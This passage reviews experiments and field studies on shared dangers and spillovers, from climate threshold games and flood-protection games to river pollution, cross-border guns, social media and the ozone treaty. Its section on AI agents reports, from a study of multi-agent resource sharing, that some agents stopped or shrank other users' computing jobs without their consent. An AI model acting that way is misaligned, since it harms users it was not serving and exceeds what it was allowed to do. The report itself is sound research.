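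A student whose nine partners buy 15 chips each can complete the target for €6 and save €15, so she gains by paying. Eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one member contributed far less than pledged. When the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded.

Barrett and Dannenberg then made the threshold itself uncertain, somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. An expensive chip cost €1. The reduced risk was worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the ordinary benefit raised the chip's value to €0.20, or €2 for all ten players together. Students pledged about 16 chips each and bought about 8. Disaster was certain in 16 of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold. The other four reduced its probability to between 80 and 93 percent, but all four suffered it when a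 spinning wheel decided the outcome.

These results match Barrett's treaty model, but the amount of uncertainty also matters. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and fail when it was wide. Their results strongly supported this prediction.

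Separate communities facing a shared danger are closer to what exit-based pluralism would produce. The political economist Elinor Ostrom argued that many decision-making centres could make progress on climate change without waiting for a global authority. In *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, players belonged to subgroups that shared one target. Players gave nothing in about two rounds out of ten when they had added incentives to contribute, and in three when they did not. In another version, subgroups could punish one another. They did so almost once a round, but contributions hardly changed. Punishment was much more effective among Gürerk and colleagues' players, who had chosen to join the punishing group and wanted a share of its pot. Subgroups that share only a danger have less reason to accept punishment from one another.

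### Building your own dam

People can protect themselves privately against some shared dangers. Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, imagine a village that expects a flood. The villagers can build one dam around the village, or a household can build one around its own house. A household with its own dam has left the common project but still lives in the village. Unlike a free rider, it gains nothing if its neighbours finish the village dam.

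Gross and De Dreu put 160 people into groups of four and gave each of them 100 points over ten rounds. A shared dam cost 160 points, or 40 each if everyone paid equally, while a private one cost between 40 and 80. Anyone without protection at the end lost any points they had kept.

A common dam saved 80 percent of players when a private dam cost 80, but 99 percent protected themselves when a private dam cost 40. Players wasted nothing at 40, because a private dam then cost the same as a fair share of the common one. Waste occurred at prices in between, where some players paid towards a common dam while others built their own. Groups generally chose the common dam only when a private one cost more than about 1.7 times a fair share. On average, they could have saved 45 points by cooperating.

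Selfishness doesn't seem to explain this. In a separate test of generosity towards a stranger, players who invested in private protection were no less generous than the rest. They may have feared that the others would fail them, or they may have liked being independent, but the experiment can't fully separate these motives.

In a second experiment, Gross and De Dreu let players punish one another at the same price as in Gürerk and colleagues' game. More groups built the common dam, but free riding did not fall. The most generous contributors punished people building their own dams, those people retaliated, and the groups ended up poorer overall. People who disliked being punished had no other group to join, and people with their own dam had little reason to care what the contributors wanted.

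### Who gets left behind

All of these players could afford a private dam. Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020), in *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, tested what happens when some people can't. They put 200 players into groups of four. In half the groups, everybody received 90 units a round. In the other half, two received 120 and two received 60. Common protection cost each group 180 units, and private protection was either unavailable or cost 75, 65, 55 or 45 units per person.

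When nobody could buy private protection, groups built common protection 78 percent of the time, and unequal incomes made no clear difference. As private protection got cheaper, cooperation declined. At a price of 45, none of the groups with equal incomes built common protection, but 93 percent of their members protected themselves privately. In groups with unequal incomes, only 55 percent of members did so, and about a quarter of these groups still built common protection.

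When individual protection costs 65 units, a player with 60 can't buy it. Even if both poorer players give everything they have to the common solution, they raise 120 units and need another 60 from the richer two. A richer player who buys her own protection keeps 55 units. If all four paid 45 towards the common solution, she would keep 75, so she too would gain from cooperating, but only if she could rely on the others.

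Richer players often contributed nothing. Poorer players put more of their resources into common protection than anyone else and ran the highest risk of losing all they had left. The earnings gap widened as private protection became cheaper. Richer players who cared more about other people's welfare contributed more, so how the poor fared depended partly on luck. This is in tension with Gross and De Dreu's finding that generosity was unrelated to building one's own dam. The results may differ because buying private protection harms other people much more when they can't do the same.

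The richer players also gained bargaining power. They tended to withdraw when the poorer players contributed less. When only the rich could afford private protection, the poor responded by contributing more, and Gross and colleagues suspect that the rich were using private protection to coerce them. In the model of secession by Leventoglu and colleagues, an easy way out helped a weak region get a fairer share from a strong one, but in this experiment the strong players had the way out.

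At the end of each set of ten rounds, players could vote to let an outsider decide what everyone should pay in the final round. Of the poorer players, 51 percent voted for this, compared with 37 percent of the richer ones, and it won a majority only 30 percent of the time. The outsiders, who had no money at stake, favoured common protection and would have narrowed the gap considerably. This result damages the case for exit-based pluralism more than a simple failure to cooperate would, because people with a way out were less willing to accept a common decision, so their exit also made agreement harder for those who had to stay.

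In the same experiment, groups cooperated best when they couldn't buy private protection, which is somewhat encouraging for dangers that nobody can escape. That may not hold for every such danger. Half of Milinski's groups failed at a risk of 90 percent, and cooperation collapsed in Barrett and Dannenberg's groups when they didn't know the threshold. Still, people may do less together to prevent a flood if the rich can buy safety from it than if it threatens everyone.

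### An AI agent for each person

A newer way to run such experiments is to use AI agents, which are programs that are built on language models and use tools to carry out tasks for people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each user had a separate agent with groups in which one agent served everyone. The users wanted different things and drew on the same limited resource, but their requests left room for compromise.

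They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings:

- **A research budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers have more computing jobs than their shared allowance can pay for.
- **A software release.** Four programmers need their corrections tested and merged before a deadline, and can't all fit in.
- **A clinic.** Urgent patients need appointments on a full calendar, so the agents have to move routine ones and rebook them.
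- **Group purchases.** Up to 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them has a particular request, sometimes for a safety reason such as the timing of medication.

Paliskara and colleagues tested up to five models in each setting: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, the sol and terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. They usually ran each scenario 20 times. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message one another.

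| Setting | Measure | One agent per user | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | Share of the best achievable value | 30% | 64% |
| Software release | Share of the best achievable value | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time, routine patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | Same | 71% | 83% |
| Group purchases | Particular request honoured | About half as often | About twice as often |

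The other models showed gaps of varying size. In the clinic with scattered facts, GPT-5.6-sol scored 57 percent with separate agents and 93 percent with a single agent. When each patient gave all the facts in a single call, the gap shrank from 36 points to 4. So part of the problem was that no separate agent had all the facts.

As research teams grew from 4 users to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent to 10 percent. In the same setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually achieved more in total, so a spillover that hurt one user often benefited another.

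Messages didn't always help. Without them, teams failed almost completely at the research budget and the group purchases. But in the clinic, where agents could read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81 percent of the time without messages and about 70 percent with them. In the group purchases, an agent often completed the order before reading a message that contained the request.

Separate agents caught up with the single agent when they had a common rule, so these results don't mean that everyone should use the same AI. In the software setting, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority did about as well as teams with a leader, which reached 97 percent and beat the single agent. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised Opus 5 teams from about 71 to 95 percent, compared with 84 for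 the single agent. Most of the group purchases that had failed succeeded when a software check made agents read their messages before paying. Each user could keep a personal agent, but somebody had to choose the priorities and procedure for all of them.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a different failure, in which agents do badly because they think too much alike. Nine agents with the same information each chose where to send a request, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running the model Sol completed 6 on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also saw a different number, but fell to 5.1 when all nine saw the same number. Groups running Gemini also improved with different numbers, while Haiku agents made the same choice whatever they saw.

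This is some evidence that variety among agents helps. Identical agents can all make the same choice, just as jurisdictions with the same hidden flaw all failed together in the earlier table of accident risks. But the variety here came from arbitrary numbers the researchers assigned, and it helped by spreading out requests. Agents with different values might also spread out their requests, or they might fight over the resource.

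Agents that share a goal can also work together very well. Paliskara and colleagues point out that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, and that simulated firms staffed by teams of agents were more effective than single agents, though less aligned with human values. The users in their own study, *Worse Together*, did not share a goal, so it is a closer test of a world where everybody chooses an AI. The test is still incomplete, because each team ran on a single model and the users disagreed about whose job or appointment should come first, not about how people ought to live.

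### From students to states

The human experiments have a similar gap. Robbett's players wanted different amounts of a public good because the experimenter paid them at different rates, and everyone in the flood games wanted to keep their money. These games test whether people will pay for something they all want, so they can't show how a community that believes in a risky technology would treat another that considers it wicked.

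The stakes were also small. Gross and colleagues' players earned €11.60 on average for about an hour, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave every student an extra €20 so that nobody could lose money overall. It isn't clear how larger stakes would change people's choices. Milinski's players gave more when the risk was higher, but frightened people with enough money might also spend more on protecting themselves. A government spends other people's money, has to win elections and may bargain with the same neighbours for decades, which could make it more or less careful than a student.

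The experimenters also decided what private protection could do. In Gross and De Dreu's village, a private dam worked perfectly if its owner paid enough. Private protection may not exist for some real dangers, and for others rich people may buy protection that fails. Players also knew the rules and usually the odds, whereas governments often dispute whether a danger exists. Paliskara and colleagues likewise supplied the team leaders and instructions that helped their agents, and they warn that shared workspaces that arise on their own may have neither.

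Above all, players could learn from failure. In Gürerk and colleagues' experiment, the group that allowed punishment earned less than its rival at first, and most people joined it only after watching the results for several rounds. In Gross and colleagues' experiment, players who lost everything received a new endowment in the next round. Survivors of a real catastrophe might have no comparable chance to try again.

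## Field studies of pollution, guns and social media

Researchers cannot make governments pollute rivers for an experiment. To study spillovers outside the laboratory, they have to look for changes that resemble an experiment, such as a factory closing or a border moving, and compare the affected places with similar places nearby.

### Moving away from toxic air

Tiebout's theory predicts that people will leave a neighbourhood when its air gets worse and come back when it improves. Banzhaf and Walsh (2008), in *Do People Vote with Their Feet*, tested this in California. Since 1987, American facilities that handle large amounts of certain hazardous chemicals have had to report what they release, and the public first saw the figures in 1989. Banzhaf and Walsh covered the state's urban areas with 25,166 half-mile-wide circles, which they treated as neighbourhoods. They compared population changes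 between the 1990 and 2000 censuses in circles near a reporting facility with those in circles farther away.

| Neighbourhood's exposure to toxic emissions | Effect on population, counting every neighbourhood equally | Effect when populous neighbourhoods count for more |
|---|---|---|
| Already exposed in 1990 | 10 to 16 percent lower | 3 to 5 percent lower |
| Newly exposed by 2000 | 5 to 9 percent lower | No clear change |
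| No longer exposed by 2000 | 5 to 7 percent higher | About 3 percent higher |

The two columns differ because large percentage changes are more common where few people live. If a neighbourhood of 50 people loses 20 percent of them and a neighbourhood of 1,000 loses 2 percent, the average loss is 11 percent, but only 30 of the 1,050 people, or about 3 percent, have left. The first column better describes what happens to places, and the second better describes what people do.

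Even the smaller figures are decent evidence that people respond to a harm that stays near its source. Many comparisons were between neighbourhoods in the same school district or postal code, so a family could move away from a facility without changing jobs or schools. That removes most of the difficulties of leaving that Somin and Alexander worried about. This kind of exit also reduces the harm, because the same emissions reach fewer people.

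In this study, cause and effect are hard to establish for facilities that opened or closed during the decade, since a firm may close because the neighbourhood is changing. The results for pollution that was already there in 1990 are more trustworthy, because later moves can't have caused it. Earlier studies of hazardous waste sites had found little movement. Banzhaf and Walsh think this is partly because those studies used census districts or counties, which can be too large to show moves of a few streets.

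Census totals also don't show who moved, or whether a neighbourhood shrank because more people left or because fewer arrived. Average household income grew by roughly 2,000 to 3,000 dollars less in already exposed neighbourhoods, although most of that gap disappeared when the comparison gave more weight to populous neighbourhoods and adjusted for other local differences. De Silva (2024), in *Tiebout Sorting and Toxic Releases*, used records of moves between American counties and found that households moving to cleaner counties were relatively rich.

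Banzhaf and Walsh's model predicts this. Cleaner air raises housing prices, so it goes to those who can afford them. A neighbourhood can even lose population as its air improves. If its air becomes cleaner than the next neighbourhood's, richer households replace poorer ones and each takes up more space. Tenants may therefore have to leave just as the air gets cleaner.

### Letting the river carry it away

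In *International Spillovers And Water Quality In Rivers*, the economist Hilary Sigman (2001) tested whether real governments behave like the tannery's town. She compared United Nations measurements from rivers that cross national borders with measurements from rivers that don't, and concluded that free riding may substantially increase pollution in shared rivers. But her estimates changed when she allowed for fixed differences between countries. This is a serious weakness, because countries that share rivers may be dirtier or more crowded for reasons unrelated to their neighbours.

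Dams raise the same problem, since a country can store water or generate power at the expense of people downstream. In *Damming the Commons*, Olmstead and Sigman (2015) mapped major dams around the world and found more of them in areas some distance upstream of a foreign country. They also found some evidence that water treaties and multinational financing reduce this free riding.

Countries without a treaty could still put pressure on one another through trade, as the communities in Kukathas's archipelago might. Sigman (2002), in *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources*, found some evidence that rivers were cleaner where the countries sharing them traded more, but the effect was small.

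Under the US Clean Water Act, the federal government lets states take over issuing and enforcing pollution permits, and states did so at different times. In a study published in 2005, Sigman followed about 500 monitoring stations from 1973 to 1995 and compared water quality at each station before and after a state upstream took control. Her index of water quality, based on five common pollutants, was about 4 percent lower downstream of states that ran their own programmes.

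That estimate is not very secure. When Sigman used annual averages, it fell to 2 percent and could have been due to chance. Even the larger figure implied a cost of only about 17 million dollars a year, or less than ten cents per American. She did not conclude that the federal government should take the permits back. Buchanan and Tullock's rule would support her, because a spillover of that size may well be worth tolerating if states know their own rivers and industries better than Washington does.

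### Brazil's moving borders

All these studies share a difficulty because rivers and mountains often determine where borders run. A stretch of river near a border may be dirty because of the border, or because a city grew up there long before anyone drew the border. The best solution is to study the same river as borders change.

Brazil redrew its county borders several times after its return to democracy. The number of counties rose from 4,491 in 1990 to 5,507 in 2000 as districts broke away to form their own. Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, matched these changes to 5,989 water measurements from 372 pairs of monitoring stations across all eight major river basins. About half of the pairs had at least one border change between or around them.

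Suppose a county contains 10 kilometres of river, and a settlement without sewers grows up 4 kilometres from the top. Its sewage flows past the county's voters for 6 kilometres, so the mayor has good reason to stop it. If the lower half of the county breaks away, the sewage passes the upper county's voters for only 1 kilometre before it crosses the new border, and the upper county's mayor has less reason to act.

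Lipscomb and Mobarak derived four predictions from this reasoning. Pollution should rise as a river approaches the border where it leaves a county. The rise should be steeper closer to the border. The trend should change once the river enters the next county, whose mayor has no reason to allow pollution upstream of his own voters. A river that crosses more borders should be dirtier.

The measurements fit all four predictions, though not equally well. Biochemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of sewage and other organic waste, rose by about 2 percent for every kilometre nearer the exit border. The rise steepened close to the border, from 1.4 percent per kilometre at a distance of 10 kilometres to 2 percent at one kilometre. Each additional border crossed added 3 percent or slightly more. The evidence for a change of trend at the border was weaker, and in some versions of the analysis the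 change could easily have been chance.

For a typical station, a county split added one border and moved the nearest exit border from 6 kilometres away to 3. Together these changes would raise the pollution measure by about 9 percent, taking an average station from 3.5 milligrams per litre to just under 4. Water above 4 is unfit for swimming and other recreation. Raw sewage measures 300 or more, so a voter on the riverbank might not notice the difference.

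Counties don't split at random, and a district that breaks away may be growing fast enough to pollute its river anyway. Lipscomb and Mobarak have several good answers to this. They compared split counties with one another, since some splits moved a border much closer to a station than others did. The pattern did not appear in the years before a split, or in measures of soil erosion, which comes largely from farmland and is much harder for a mayor to steer towards a border. Splitting also usually increased the total money available to the two new governments, which should have made the water cleaner.

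How the counties did it is less clear. Brazilian counties control zoning and can fine polluters, and they most often blamed sewage for their own dirty water. Lipscomb and Mobarak suspect that mayors let unsewered settlements spread along the lower part of the river. Satellite images show slightly more growth in night-time light there after a split, but the difference is probably too small to explain the whole effect.

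These findings are evidence against the reply that new borders don't create new dangers. In Brazil, the water got dirtier after counties split, even though the river and the people were the same, because the new governments had less reason to keep it clean. This happened even though the counties were still inside the same state, under state and federal laws that set minimum standards. A higher authority is therefore not enough if it leaves communities in charge of the decisions that cause the spillover.

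However, some of these districts left because the formula for federal grants favours small counties, and others because the old county was too big or spent its money elsewhere. They did not leave over disagreements about how to live. People who founded a county around a shared belief might take either more or less care of their neighbours' water.

### Whether the neighbours can settle it themselves

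Brazil has tried to solve the problem with river basin committees, in which federal, state and county officials bargain over the river with water users and local groups. The committees resemble the river association that the tannery's neighbours could form. Lipscomb and Mobarak report that pollution rose by 2.1 percent with each kilometre towards the border in areas without an operating committee, but by only 0.3 percent in areas with one.

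The evidence for this apparent success of voluntary cooperation is thin. Only 339 of the measurements, from 23 stations, came from places with a working committee, and the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance. Lipscomb and Mobarak call the result suggestive. They also say the border effect vanishes when the mayors on either side belong to the same party, but their published regression gives a rise of about 3 percent per kilometre when the parties differ and 2.9 percent when they match.

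Merging the jurisdictions is a more drastic remedy. *The Environmental and Economic Consequences of Internalizing Border Spillovers*, presented at the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), examines more than 3,000 mergers of Chinese townships between 2002 and 2008. After a merger, a polluting factory that had stood at the edge of a township could be in the middle of one. Such factories then received smaller subsidies and paid higher taxes in practice. Land prices and new housing increased near the old borders, which suggests that people found those places better to live in, but the factories became less productive.

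Local government became more tolerant of pollution when a border was drawn near its source in Brazil, and less tolerant when one was removed in China. Both results strongly support the premise that separate governments, left to themselves, will do too little about harm that flows across their borders. They don't show that larger jurisdictions are always better, because a merger also obliges people to share every other decision, such as shop hours.

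### Air pollution from other regions

Air pollution is harder to trace to its source than river pollution, which comes from upstream. In *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers*, Hatfield and Kosec compared American metropolitan areas that have many local governments with those that have few. They used natural topography to predict the number of governments, so that local politics or industry would not distort the comparison. Areas with more governments had worse air and more of the pollutants linked to cancer, and the researchers estimate that the extra pollution lowered house values by at least 3 percent. The method assumes that hills and streams affect the air only through the number of governments. Hills can also trap smog, so the result depends heavily on how well the study allowed for that.

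This finding is awkward for anyone who relies on Tiebout's model, because it suggests that having as many communities as the model needs makes the air dirtier for everyone in the area.

In *Transboundary health impacts of transported global air pollution and international trade*, Zhang and colleagues (2017) estimated how many people worldwide die early because of fine particles from another region. They divided the world into 13 regions and linked four kinds of model to tally emissions, trace them to goods and their buyers, simulate how winds carried the particles, and convert exposure into deaths. Pollution emitted in a different region caused some 411,000, or 12 percent, of the about 3.45 million early deaths from fine particles in 2007.

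So about seven-eighths of the deaths were not due to pollution from another region, which seems encouraging for separate policies in regions as large as China or Western Europe. A much larger share of the pollution from smaller jurisdictions crosses their borders. *Premature mortality related to United States cross-state air pollution* (Dedoussi, Eastham and colleagues, 2020) modelled emissions from 2005 to 2018 and found that between 41 and 53 percent of the early deaths caused by an average state's emissions happened in other states. The share would presumably be higher still for town-sized communities, the kind Nozick and Alexander had in mind.

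Cleaner power stations greatly reduced these cross-state deaths over the period. Federal rules were part of the reason, and so was cheap natural gas, which required no agreement between governments.

Zhang and colleagues also grouped deaths by where the goods were consumed. About 762,000 early deaths, or 22 percent of the total, came from pollution released in making goods for consumers in another region. Pollution from China caused roughly 3,100 early deaths in Western Europe and the United States in 2007, while goods bought in those regions were linked to more than 108,000 early deaths in China. A family that moves abroad from an industrial city to a clean one may escape the pollution but still buy the goods that cause it.

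The second set of figures calls for caution. Linking a death to a shopper is an accounting exercise. If Europeans had bought nothing from a Chinese factory, it might have closed, or it might have sold its goods at home. Nobody observed the other deaths directly either, since a death certificate doesn't record where a particle came from. An error in any of the four models would affect the total. Chinese air has also become much cleaner since 2007.

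### Why a comparison of neighbours can't measure a global harm

Zhang and colleagues had to use models because the usual method, a field study comparing people whom a harm reached with people it didn't, was not working. Banzhaf and Walsh had a mild version of this problem in California. If emissions drifted farther than they assumed, the neighbourhoods they treated as clean were polluted too, and their comparison understated the effect of pollution.

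Comparing places near a source with places far from it cannot detect a harm that reaches everyone equally. If a gas from one country shortened every life on Earth by a year, a researcher comparing neighboring countries with distant ones would find no difference and might report that the gas was harmless. The method works best for spillovers that fade with distance, which are also the ones people can avoid by moving.

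The studies of neighbours show that officials take less care over harm that lands on outsiders. How far this applies to a global public bad is a matter of judgement. A country that warms the whole planet suffers some of the warming itself, which gives it more reason for restraint than a Brazilian mayor whose sewage leaves the county for good. But its own share of the damage may be tiny, and it has to bargain with two hundred countries instead of one neighbour. Climate and ozone policy are a more direct test because they deal with global harms.

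### Guns bought under another state's law

American gun laws differ widely from state to state. These differences allow a form of exit-based pluralism, in which people who want to carry a rifle can live in one state and people who want to avoid guns can live in another. But guns are easy to carry across state lines, since no one has to stop at the border.

When the police recover a gun, they can ask a federal agency to trace it to the shop that first sold it. Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a campaign group, reported in *Trace the Guns* (2010) that about 30 percent of the guns successfully traced in 2009 had come from another state, and that ten states had supplied nearly half of those. The economist Brian Knight used trace data in *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities* (2013) and found that guns tended to flow from states with weak gun laws to states with strict ones, and that more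 of them moved between states that were close together.

One would expect that pattern if traffickers buy guns where they are easy to get and sell them where they are hard to get. But it doesn't show whether the trafficking does any harm, since a criminal who couldn't get a gun from a neighboring state might have found one at home. Knight therefore checked whether criminals were more likely to have guns in states whose neighbors had weak gun laws, and found that they were.

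Trace data have well-known faults. The police don't trace every gun they find, and the ones they choose may be unusual. A gun can also cross a state line because its owner moved house, then be stolen years later. These faults probably affect the exact numbers more than the direction of the flow, which would be a strange coincidence if guns crossed state lines only because their owners moved.

The strict state's law still has some effect, because a buyer has to travel or pay a trafficker, and the importance of distance in Knight's results suggests that this is a real obstacle. But someone who moves to a strict state gets only part of what they moved for, because neighbouring states' laws still influence how many armed criminals they live among.

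In 2004 the US Congress let a ten-year federal ban on assault weapons expire, which provided something closer to an experiment. California kept its own ban, while Texas, Arizona and New Mexico had none. Dube, Dube and García-Ponce (2013), in *Cross-Border Spillover*, compared Mexican municipalities near those three states with municipalities near California.

Before 2004 the same federal ban covered the American states neighbouring both sets of towns. After it ended, total killings, killings with guns and the number of guns seized by the authorities all rose more in the towns near Texas, Arizona and New Mexico. The researchers estimate that homicides increased by about 60 percent more at the border crossings into those states than in places 100 miles away, and that the end of the ban led to nearly 240 additional deaths a year in the border area.

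Something else that happened on that part of the border at the same time, such as a war between drug cartels, could explain the increase. This is less of a worry because the study stops in 2006, before the worst of Mexico's drug violence. The increase was also largest where local elections had become competitive and trafficking was heavy. Dube and colleagues think that new parties in office had upset old understandings between officials and cartels. The same change in American law might therefore have led to far fewer deaths on a quieter border.

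A family in Ciudad Juárez had no vote in Texas or in Congress, but it could have reduced its risk by moving south, since the effect weakened with distance. Like the river pollution, the guns were therefore a spillover on neighbours rather than a global public bad. Even so, Mexicans' ability to move would be a poor defence of Texan freedom.

### Quitting a platform that everyone else uses

Leaving a social media platform is free and takes about a minute, so if exit works anywhere, it should work here. An economist would normally infer that people who stay are getting something they value, as Tiebout did about families who stay in a town.

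Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this inference on American college students. They asked the students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. The average was 59 dollars for TikTok and 47 dollars for Instagram. They then asked the same question but told the students to suppose that most others at their university were leaving too. Finally, they asked whether the students would want the whole group, themselves included, to be taken off the platform. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that their choices might be carried out.

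On average, users would have paid 28 dollars to get everyone off TikTok and 10 dollars to get everyone off Instagram. About 64 percent of TikTok users and 48 percent of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed.

The two sets of answers are consistent. If a world without TikTok counts as zero, an average user with an account is at −28, because she would pay 28 to have TikTok gone for everyone. Quitting alone would lose her another 59 and put her at −87. She stays because leaving is worse, but a company looking at her behaviour would conclude that she was satisfied.

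| Average student, in dollars for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −28 | −10 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −87 | −57 |

The harm falls hardest on the person who leaves. Much of it presumably comes from missing what one's friends are talking about. The tannery case has no counterpart to this, and a family that moves to another valley at least gets away from the polluted water.

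This evidence is limited because the students were young, the period was four weeks, and a promise to take a whole campus offline is harder to believe than an offer of cash for deactivating one's own account. People might also feel differently after a year without the platform. The trap involves only the people whose company a user would miss, so a school that bans phones, or forty friends who quit together, could get most of the benefit without persuading the rest of the world. Such a group exit would still need an agreement within the group, but a much smaller one than an agreement covering everybody.

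### People harmed by what others read

Social media can affect people who stay off it, even when they aren't missing out on anything. Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied attacks on refugees in Germany, where there were more than 3,000 in about two years from the start of 2015. They measured anti-refugee feeling by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland, a right-wing party. In weeks with many such posts, attacks increased more in towns where people used Facebook heavily than in otherwise similar towns where they didn't.

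This alone would not prove much, because a crime or a political speech might have prompted both the posts and the attacks, and towns with many Facebook users might simply react more strongly to the news. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at weeks with Facebook or local internet outages. The outages had nothing to do with refugees, yet the link between online hostility and attacks largely disappeared during them. This is persuasive evidence that Facebook was spreading hostility and not just reflecting it. It is less informative about the total number of attacks, since some of the attackers might have struck later or in another way.

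A refugee could not protect himself by deleting his social media account. He was also not free to move to a friendlier town, because German authorities assigned asylum seekers to particular places and often required them to stay. Alexander's ban on broadcasting unwanted media into a community would not have helped either, because the posts weren't aimed at refugees and the people who read them wanted to read them.

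Shared sources of information can also deteriorate for people who take no part in the change. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, studied Stack Overflow, where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there fell by about 25 percent relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where few people could use ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics.

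Experienced users cut back on posting about as much as beginners, and the quality of the remaining posts didn't change much, so the site was losing more than duplicate and easy questions. Each programmer who asked a chatbot privately probably got a quicker answer, but others could no longer find that answer on the site, including those who preferred to avoid chatbots.

Wikipedia may face something similar. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that human visits had fallen by roughly 8 percent in a year, and blamed this partly on search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, often with material from Wikipedia. It warned that fewer visitors could mean fewer volunteers and donors. Unlike the fall at Stack Overflow, this one was not measured against a comparison group, and young people were also turning to video for information. The figures don't show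 whether the articles have become worse.

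## What treaties on shared harms have achieved

Ozone depletion and climate change are the two best-documented cases of how separate governments deal with harms that reach everyone, and they have turned out very differently. Governments have phased out nearly all the chemicals that destroy ozone. They have been negotiating about carbon dioxide since the early 1990s, but emissions from fossil fuels have grown by about two-thirds in that time.

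### How the ozone treaty got everyone to join

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up and break down the ozone. In 1987 a group of governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, under which industrialised countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It took effect in 1989, after enough countries had ratified it to account for two-thirds of world consumption. Every country has now ratified it.

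Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and later to stop importing refrigerators and air conditioners containing CFCs from them. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, and more of them each time another country joined. The limits also made it pointless for a chemical firm to escape the rules by moving to a country that hadn't signed, because members wouldn't buy what it made there.

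China and India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer. Their people had done little to cause the damage and wanted cheap refrigerators. The treaty already gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members set up a fund through which richer countries pay poorer ones' added cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

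Substitutes for CFCs were also being developed. A few companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop. These companies expected to sell the substitutes, so a ban threatened them much less than it would have if they had nothing else to sell.

The incentives may not deserve all the credit. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites a US government estimate from the time that the treaty would cost the United States 21 billion dollars and bring it benefits of over 3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if every other country had done nothing, the benefits to Americans would have been more than 1.3 trillion. These figures are uncertain because many of those deaths lay far in the future, but even if the benefits were overstated fiftyfold, they would still have exceeded the cost of acting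 alone. The United States was therefore like one of the five large blocs in the earlier example, with a reason to act whatever the others did. The trade limits and the fund mattered most for countries with less to gain.

The members can also tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers without unanimous agreement. This takes a two-thirds majority that includes most of the richer members and most of the poorer ones, and the change then binds even members who voted against it. In practice governments nearly always look for consensus, but a country that tries to hold out knows that the others could outvote it.

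Adding a new chemical to the treaty takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In Kigali in 2016, the members adopted one for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs don't damage the ozone layer, but they trap a great deal of heat. In July 2026 the head of the treaty's administrative office, the Ozone Secretariat, was still urging 25 countries to ratify. World production and consumption of HFCs nevertheless peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and almost all the participating countries met their first targets.

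### Recovery, and the gaps in it

Members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the chemicals already in the air last for decades. If governments keep their present policies, it should return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment, as the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reported in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

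Unusual weather made the ozone hole of 2026 the seventh-largest in 48 years of measurements, so its size is not evidence that the treaty is failing. Scientists quoted by NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, calculate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air still held the same amount of ozone-depleting chemicals as in 2000.

A more worrying problem is the loophole for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products. The negotiators exempted these chemicals because they believed that only 0.5 percent would leak and that production would decline. Instead, this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. About 3.6 percent now leaks, which at current rates could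 delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). In 2025 the members postponed a decision on the exemption, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

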